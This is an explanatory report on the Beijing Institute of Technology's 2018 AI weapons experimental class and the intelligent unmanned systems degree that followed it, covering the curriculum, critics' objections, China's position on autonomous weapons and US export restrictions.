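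The degree has just as little weapons content, although the national catalogue lists it under weapons. No listed course is devoted to warheads, explosives or launch systems. If the 2018 students studied these subjects, they probably did so through the special zone, their mentors or courses from BIT's older weapons degrees.

### Law and ethics

BIT required graduates to recognise the legal and ethical problems of unmanned systems, and gave these subjects a large place in its argument for opening the degree. It described the field as partly a social science, said researchers needed to study the legal regulation of unmanned systems, and named ethics, management and law among the field's foundations.

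The course list includes little of this. It has a one-credit course on management. Law appears in a compulsory political course on morality and basic law, and in an optional, non-credit 16-hour course on intellectual property. No listed course covers the law of war or the ethics of weapons. This is a serious gap for people who may design target-recognition software, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants.

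The application lists course titles but no syllabuses, so a teacher could have raised these questions in the introduction to unmanned systems or in a project. Students also had to take six credits of general cultural courses. Still, a student could apparently meet every listed requirement without taking a course in either subject.

The general requirement to consider law and ethics is fairly standard at BIT. The *武器系统与工程专业培养方案* (2025), the university's plan for a related degree in weapons systems, also requires graduates to understand engineering projects from legal and ethical points of view. The 2019 application's more specific concern about unmanned systems looks like BIT's own addition, which makes the lack of a course on it harder to explain.

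### What had changed by 2025

BIT's *智能无人系统技术专业培养方案* (2025) is a later plan for the same degree. BIT has a separate plan for the degree's vehicle track. The totals below come from adding up the courses in each plan.

| | 2019 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credits needed to graduate | 154.5 | 148.5 |
| Political theory | 14 | 18 |
| Navigation and guidance | 2, optional | 3, required |
| Integrated projects in unmanned systems | 4 | 11 |
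| Graduation project | 12 | 8 |
| First required AI course | Semester 6 | Semester 1 |

Whether the amount of AI rose depends on what counts as an AI course. BIT now labels some courses "AI-integrated", and the required ones carry 22 credits, or about 15% of the degree. But the label covers courses such as overall system design, and BIT does not say how much AI each contains. Only two required courses, machine learning and an introduction to AI and computing, are plainly about AI, and together they carry five credits. Counting a required course on intelligent perception would bring the total to eight, still below the ten in 2019. Data mining and multi-machine control no longer have their own courses.

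The earlier start is probably the more important change. Students who take AI in their first semester and machine learning in their fifth can use both in the integrated projects, whereas the 2019 plan left them little time to do so before graduation. There is also an optional course in automatic target recognition, but its title alone does not show whether BIT meant software to help a human operator or software for an autonomous weapon.

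The teaching of law and ethics changed less. Intellectual property law became compulsory, and "engineering ethics" now appears in the heading of a graduation requirement. Under that heading, BIT asks students to want to serve the country through the arms industry and to take pride in weapons work. There is still no course on the law of war or weapons ethics.

None of this applied to the 2018 class, which was due to graduate in 2022. Beijing Institute of Technology's *2024版智能无人系统技术专业培养方案* (2024) lists the same courses and credits, so the changes date from 2024 at the latest. The institute's *2025年北京理工大学本科教育教学改革项目拟立项名单* (2025), a list of proposed teaching projects, includes one to improve the conditions for the degree's core courses.

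### Through-training and the doctorate

Chinese students who want a postgraduate place usually sit a national entrance examination. Universities can exempt strong students by recommending them for admission, known as *baoyan*. Under through-training, or *guantong*, a university plans the bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate as one course of study. A student can begin postgraduate classes before finishing the bachelor's degree and continue the same line of research.

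BIT had favoured this approach since at least July 2016, when a headline in its press list reported a vice-president's view that students in defence subjects should have through-training. The special zone had its own *baoyan* channel into postgraduate study, and in 2020 Wang wrote that the zone could also set aside the usual division between degrees and train students over a longer period with its partner institutions. He also wrote that the experimental class received through-training, but did not say how many students would continue or how long they would take.

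Under the 2025 plan, for example, fourth-year students who have secured a recommended place may start postgraduate courses early, including numerical analysis, matrix analysis and research ethics. They choose freely, with no minimum number of credits. Students who entered through the Strong Foundation Plan, a national admissions scheme for subjects the state considers strategic, can continue in weapons science or move into fields such as AI, computer science or control engineering. The 2018 class would have reached its fourth year in autumn 2021, and its rules may have been different.

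BIT already had a doctoral programme for students who stayed in weapons science. According to BIT's 2016 postgraduate plan, the subject had taken doctoral students since 1984 and offered six research directions. One of these, weapons system design, closely matches the "overall weapon design" speciality open to the 2018 students.

Such routes usually have conditions. In one experimental class at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, students can apply to go straight from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate only if they rank in the top half after three semesters and have failed no courses. Nobody has published the equivalent rules for the 2018 class at BIT. Chen wrote that the students were "expected" to continue to a doctorate, which could mean anything from a firm commitment to a hope. *China recruits 31 ‘patriotic’ teens for training in AI weapons program* states without qualification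 that they proceed to one.

In its 2019 application, BIT made a very different forecast. All 30 of the new degree's yearly graduates would take jobs rather than continue studying. Ten would go to Norinco, eight to the state aviation group, six to a state space group, three to the electronics group, one to the shipbuilding group and two to private companies.

The forecast does not directly contradict the plans for the 2018 class, because it concerns students who would enter from 2020. The form's purpose probably explains why BIT forecast that no graduates would go on to postgraduate study. BIT had to show that employers needed the graduates, and a table with every student in a job supported that case. BIT could instead have wanted doctorates for a selected pilot class and jobs for the graduates of an ordinary degree, but it would be odd to build a route into postgraduate study and expect nobody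 to use it. According to Wang and colleagues, 90% of the 2022 graduates from BIT's weapons degrees were going on to postgraduate study, so the forecast of zero is a poor guide to what BIT's weapons students did.

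## What critics said and what became of the programme

Chen quoted two outside critics in his story. Eleonore Pauwels, a fellow in emerging cybertechnologies at the United Nations University in New York, was worried about how the course would teach young people to think about AI, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was worried about the weapons.

### Pauwels's objections

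Pauwels thought no other university had set out so aggressively to make the next generation design and use AI for military purposes. In Chen's full story, Pauwels acknowledged that the United States had similar programmes, such as those of the Defence Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), but said they worked in relative secrecy and employed only the best of the established scientists. BIT, by contrast, was training students to weaponise AI, a concept she found "extremely powerful and troubling".

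She feared that the students would come to see AI as a means of turning self-learning, intelligent and automated systems into weapons. An engineer who moves into arms work at 35 has usually seen the same methods used for something else, but BIT's students would learn about AI as a weapons technology in their first year, and some might never think of it in any other way.

Pauwels also expected them to combine AI with biotechnology, quantum computing, nanotechnology and robotics. Her examples were swarms of robots that put toxins into food supplies and weapons that use genetics to target specific populations. She also foresaw highly automated cyberattacks and an "internet of Battle Things", in which networked robots and sensors attack, defend and gather intelligence. She said that under civil-military fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and the civilian economy,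 someone could use a military prototype to monitor or harm civilians.

The claim that BIT was first is hard to check, and DARPA is a weak comparison because it funds research and does not award degrees. BIT already offered weapons degrees to school-leavers. The 2018 programme was new in its emphasis on AI and its special treatment of a small group.

Some evidence supports her fear about how the students would see AI. They had to choose a speciality after one semester, and BIT's 2019 plan for the degree that followed had no course on the law of war. But most of that plan was ordinary engineering, which a graduate could also use to build a rescue robot. In 2022, Wang and colleagues listed prize-winning projects by BIT's weapons students that included civilian machines, such as a robot that taps rubber trees and a wind-powered device for monitoring the condition of structures.

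The genetic weapons are far more speculative. The only biology course in BIT's 2019 application is a 16-hour introduction, and none of the 30 teachers listed genetics or biotechnology as a research field. Wang did name brain science among the subjects BIT wanted to connect with weapons, but did not explain for what purpose. Pauwels was describing what students might one day imagine, which a course list cannot disprove, but they would have had to learn the biology elsewhere.

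Her claim about civil-military fusion was better supported, at least as a matter of policy. BIT names it in the 2019 application as part of the university's mission. Before proposing the new degree, BIT consulted state arms groups and private companies, including Wuhan Guide Infrared, which makes thermal cameras. These cameras can be used to guide missiles or to monitor streets at night, but there is no evidence that the 2018 students worked on surveillance.

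### Russell's objection

Russell called the programme "a very bad idea". He said that machines should never decide to kill humans, that such weapons quickly become weapons of mass destruction, and that they make war more likely.

The argument about mass destruction depends on how many drones can be used at once. A remotely controlled drone needs an operator's attention, which limits how many an army can use. If drones find their own targets, a small group could launch thousands. The film *Slaughterbots*, a still from which illustrated Chen's story, depicts cheap drones that use facial recognition to find their victims. Russell, who appears in the film, hoped the students would begin their course by watching it.

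His objection applies to BIT only if the class was going to work on autonomous weapons.

Other commentators were more concerned about reliability. Slaughter and May's *AI Military Solutions?*, a short comment on the news, asked how people could trust a semi-autonomous weapon when they did not yet trust a self-driving car. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, since other drivers rarely try to deceive the car, while an enemy will use camouflage and decoys. The law firm also expected military links to bring more scrutiny and restrictions to AI research in general.

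### The Chinese government's answer

China's foreign ministry replied to Chen in general terms. It said that China was developing and applying AI for economic, social, scientific and technological progress, that it was very aware of the possible problems with lethal autonomous weapons, and that it encouraged other countries to explore preventive measures. As Chen reported it, the ministry's reply did not address the students or what BIT would teach them.

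China had set out its position in more detail at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to the security-law site Lawfare, China supported a similar binding protocol for autonomous weapons in December 2016. In its April 2018 position paper, China no longer did so and emphasised how existing legal norms might apply.

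In the passages Chen quoted from that paper, China warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold of war and make wars more frequent, which is almost the same as Russell's third argument. But China also asked for more discussion first and opposed any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology".

On 13 April 2018, a few days after submitting the paper, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports, citing the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that the delegation limited the proposal to use, so countries could still develop the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

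China also defined these weapons very narrowly. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an essay that draws on interviews with Chinese delegates, lists indiscriminate effects and evolution among the defining characteristics. A device has indiscriminate effects if it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it evolves if it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected. A drone that picks its own targets but can tell a tank from a bus would fall outside this definition. The delegates did not consider the definition narrow, because they thought that weapons with no human oversight at all could soon exist.

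China's later papers continued to focus on the most extreme weapons. In a working paper for the talks, China (2022) proposed concentrating on systems with "autonomous killing capabilities" and warned that a broader discussion would make agreement harder, because much of the technology also has civilian uses. China (2025) said that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and that countries should try to minimise collateral casualties.

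The government could therefore support a ban in Geneva and a weapons class in Beijing without contradicting itself. Even if the class had worked on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on use alone would have allowed it. This does little to answer Pauwels's objection, which was to the training.

### Testing the "killer bots" headline

Chen's text alone does not support the headline, because it does not show that the class would build weapons that choose whom to kill. Such weapons come up mainly in Russell's remarks and in the Chinese government's statements on arms control. Chen describes the students as future AI weapons scientists, but an AI weapon may be guided, remotely controlled or autonomous.

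In its 2019 application, BIT puts autonomy and intelligence at the core of the new degree and emphasises machines that plan, act and make decisions for themselves. A search-and-rescue robot also has to plan its own route through a collapsed building, and the civilian examples in the application are of this kind, although the emphasis on autonomy sounds like a description of killer robots when read next to the word "weapons".

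More recent evidence is more clearly military. BIT's 2025 list of proposed teaching projects includes textbooks on swarms of intelligent munitions and on loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. In some designs an operator watches the video and selects the target, while in others software could select it. At least two of the people named in the 2019 application to teach AI have related interests. The teacher listed for data mining is the lead author of the loitering-weapons book, and one of the two listed for the main AI course is preparing a new edition of a book on target detection and recognition.

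Wang and colleagues list a student project that comes closer still, an underwater "biomimetic munition" against infiltration that won a third prize in a national contest in November 2021. Radio works badly under water, so a munition waiting there for intruders might well have to act without an operator. However, the application gives only the title and does not credit the project to the 2018 class, which was then in its fourth year.

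Much of BIT's weapons expertise is in a much older kind of automation. In his 2020 report, Wang lists two series of nine textbooks each, one on fuzes and one on detecting nearby objects and controlling the damage. A proximity fuze senses when a shell or missile is close enough to its target and sets off the warhead. No human could react in time to do this, but a person has already chosen the target. BIT could put a lot of AI into such devices without making an autonomous weapon.

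The term "killer bots" in the headline therefore goes beyond what anyone has shown, though "AI weapons" would have been fair. No known document shows that the 2018 class was assigned to build weapons that select their own targets. The students probably learned skills needed to build such weapons, and BIT has not published a rule that a human must approve each attack.

### The degree that followed

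The class led to a more permanent programme, a degree in intelligent unmanned systems technology. BIT applied for the degree in July 2019, and by 18 March 2020 the application had succeeded, according to Wang. The university planned to admit 30 students in 2020 and more each year after that, with the first graduates in 2024. It also expected to hire four or five teachers a year for three years.

BIT calls this China's first new-style engineering degree in the weapons group. "New-style engineering" (*xin gongke*) is an official label for degrees in emerging fields and older degrees that universities have modernised. In October 2022 a panel of seven experts endorsed the description and recommended BIT's wider teaching reform for a national first prize. Four of the seven worked at research institutes or academies of the armed forces, and one came from Norinco. Their approval is good evidence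 that the military establishment liked the reform, but weaker evidence that the teaching was good, because BIT hosted the meeting and the experts relied on the applicants' presentation and files.

The degree continued after the pilot. BIT posted a teaching plan in August 2023 under which graduates could work on unmanned systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It then published plans for the 2024 and 2025 intakes, and the 2025 plan was on its website in June 2026. By then the degree also had a separate track for unmanned vehicles, intended to serve national security as well as the economy. The plans do not give the number of students, so it is unclear whether the intake grew as the university had hoped.

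The subject also spread beyond BIT. In December 2019 the university held the first national student contest in intelligent electromechanical systems, which was Wang's name for the experimental class. Wang and colleagues say the contest has served more than 100 universities and almost 10,000 students. Entrants can build civilian machines, such as the rubber-tapping robot, so they are not all weapons designers. Still, if Pauwels was right to worry about 31 students, an established degree and a national contest matter more than the original class.

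No later class under the name "intelligent weapons systems" is known. The new degree probably replaced the pilot in 2020, but it is unclear whether BIT recruited another experimental class in 2019.

### Class 02921801

The class number 02921801, which appears in two headlines on BIT's list of press reports, may be the best trace of the students. The "18" is probably the year of entry. The "02" may stand for the School of Mechatronical Engineering, because nearly all the specialist course codes in the 2025 plan begin with 10002, while mechanical engineering course codes begin with 10003. If so, the number fits BIT's statement that this school founded the 2018 class.

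The class's project review took place at the proposal stage, which matches Wang's account that students defend a plan before starting work. The headline does not name the projects, so readers cannot tell from it whether any involved weapons.

It is also unclear which degree the students received. The new degree was due to produce its first graduates in 2024, two years after the 2018 class should have finished. Unless BIT made special arrangements, the 31 students must have graduated in one of its older subjects. According to the 2019 application, BIT drew the new degree's teachers from three of these: weapons systems, detection and guidance, and mechatronic engineering. China's catalogue lists the first two in the weapons group and the third under mechanical engineering.

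### What the graduate figures can show

Wang and colleagues' figures for postgraduate study (90% in 2022) and defence employment (85% in 2018, up from 64% in 2010) cover all of BIT's weapons graduates. The postgraduate figure is for the right year but does not separate out the class. If BIT's weapons degrees had 310 graduates in 2022, for example, 279 would have continued their studies and 31 would not. The whole class could then have continued, or none of it, although the second is very unlikely for a selected group with its own route to a doctorate. If the students graduated in mechatronic engineering, BIT may not have counted them at all. The 90% also includes all postgraduate study, so it does not show how many graduates began a doctorate or stayed in weapons research.

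The class cannot have caused the rise in defence employment, because its students had only just arrived in 2018. That year's graduates had started about three years before BIT decided to create the special zone. Other reforms since 2010 may have helped, but arms makers may also have been hiring more people, and Wang and colleagues offer no comparison with similar universities.

The same prize application may contain better evidence. Wang and colleagues date the completion of their reform to September 2018 and claim four years of practical testing, a period in which the 2018 class should have graduated. They devote a chart to the training results of "the 2018 experimental class", but in the surrounding text they say only that experimental and special classes had achieved notable results, and give no figures for graduates, doctoral students or recruits to the arms industry.

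The ten students whom the zone named for postgraduate places in October 2020 had entered BIT in 2017, so that list does not cover the 2018 class. The equivalent list for the 2018 entrants would have appeared in autumn 2021, but none has been found. No public record shows that a member of the class has completed a doctorate or now leads a weapons project. Someone who went straight from a bachelor's degree in 2022 to a doctorate could well still be studying in 2026.

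### Export restrictions and the Geneva talks

In December 2020 the US government added BIT to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), in the Federal Register on 22 December, though the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that it had taken effect on the 18th. Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 77 Companies and Individuals to the Entity List* (2020) quotes the stated ground, that BIT had acquired or tried to acquire American goods for programmes of the People's Liberation Army. This supports the critics' view of BIT as a military institution, but the charge concerned purchases, not the class.

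The UN talks in Geneva may eventually lead to rules that address Russell's objection, but not Pauwels's, because the talks concern weapons, not university teaching. If governments adopt a definition as narrow as China's was in 2018, the rules will probably cover very little of what BIT's students learn to build.
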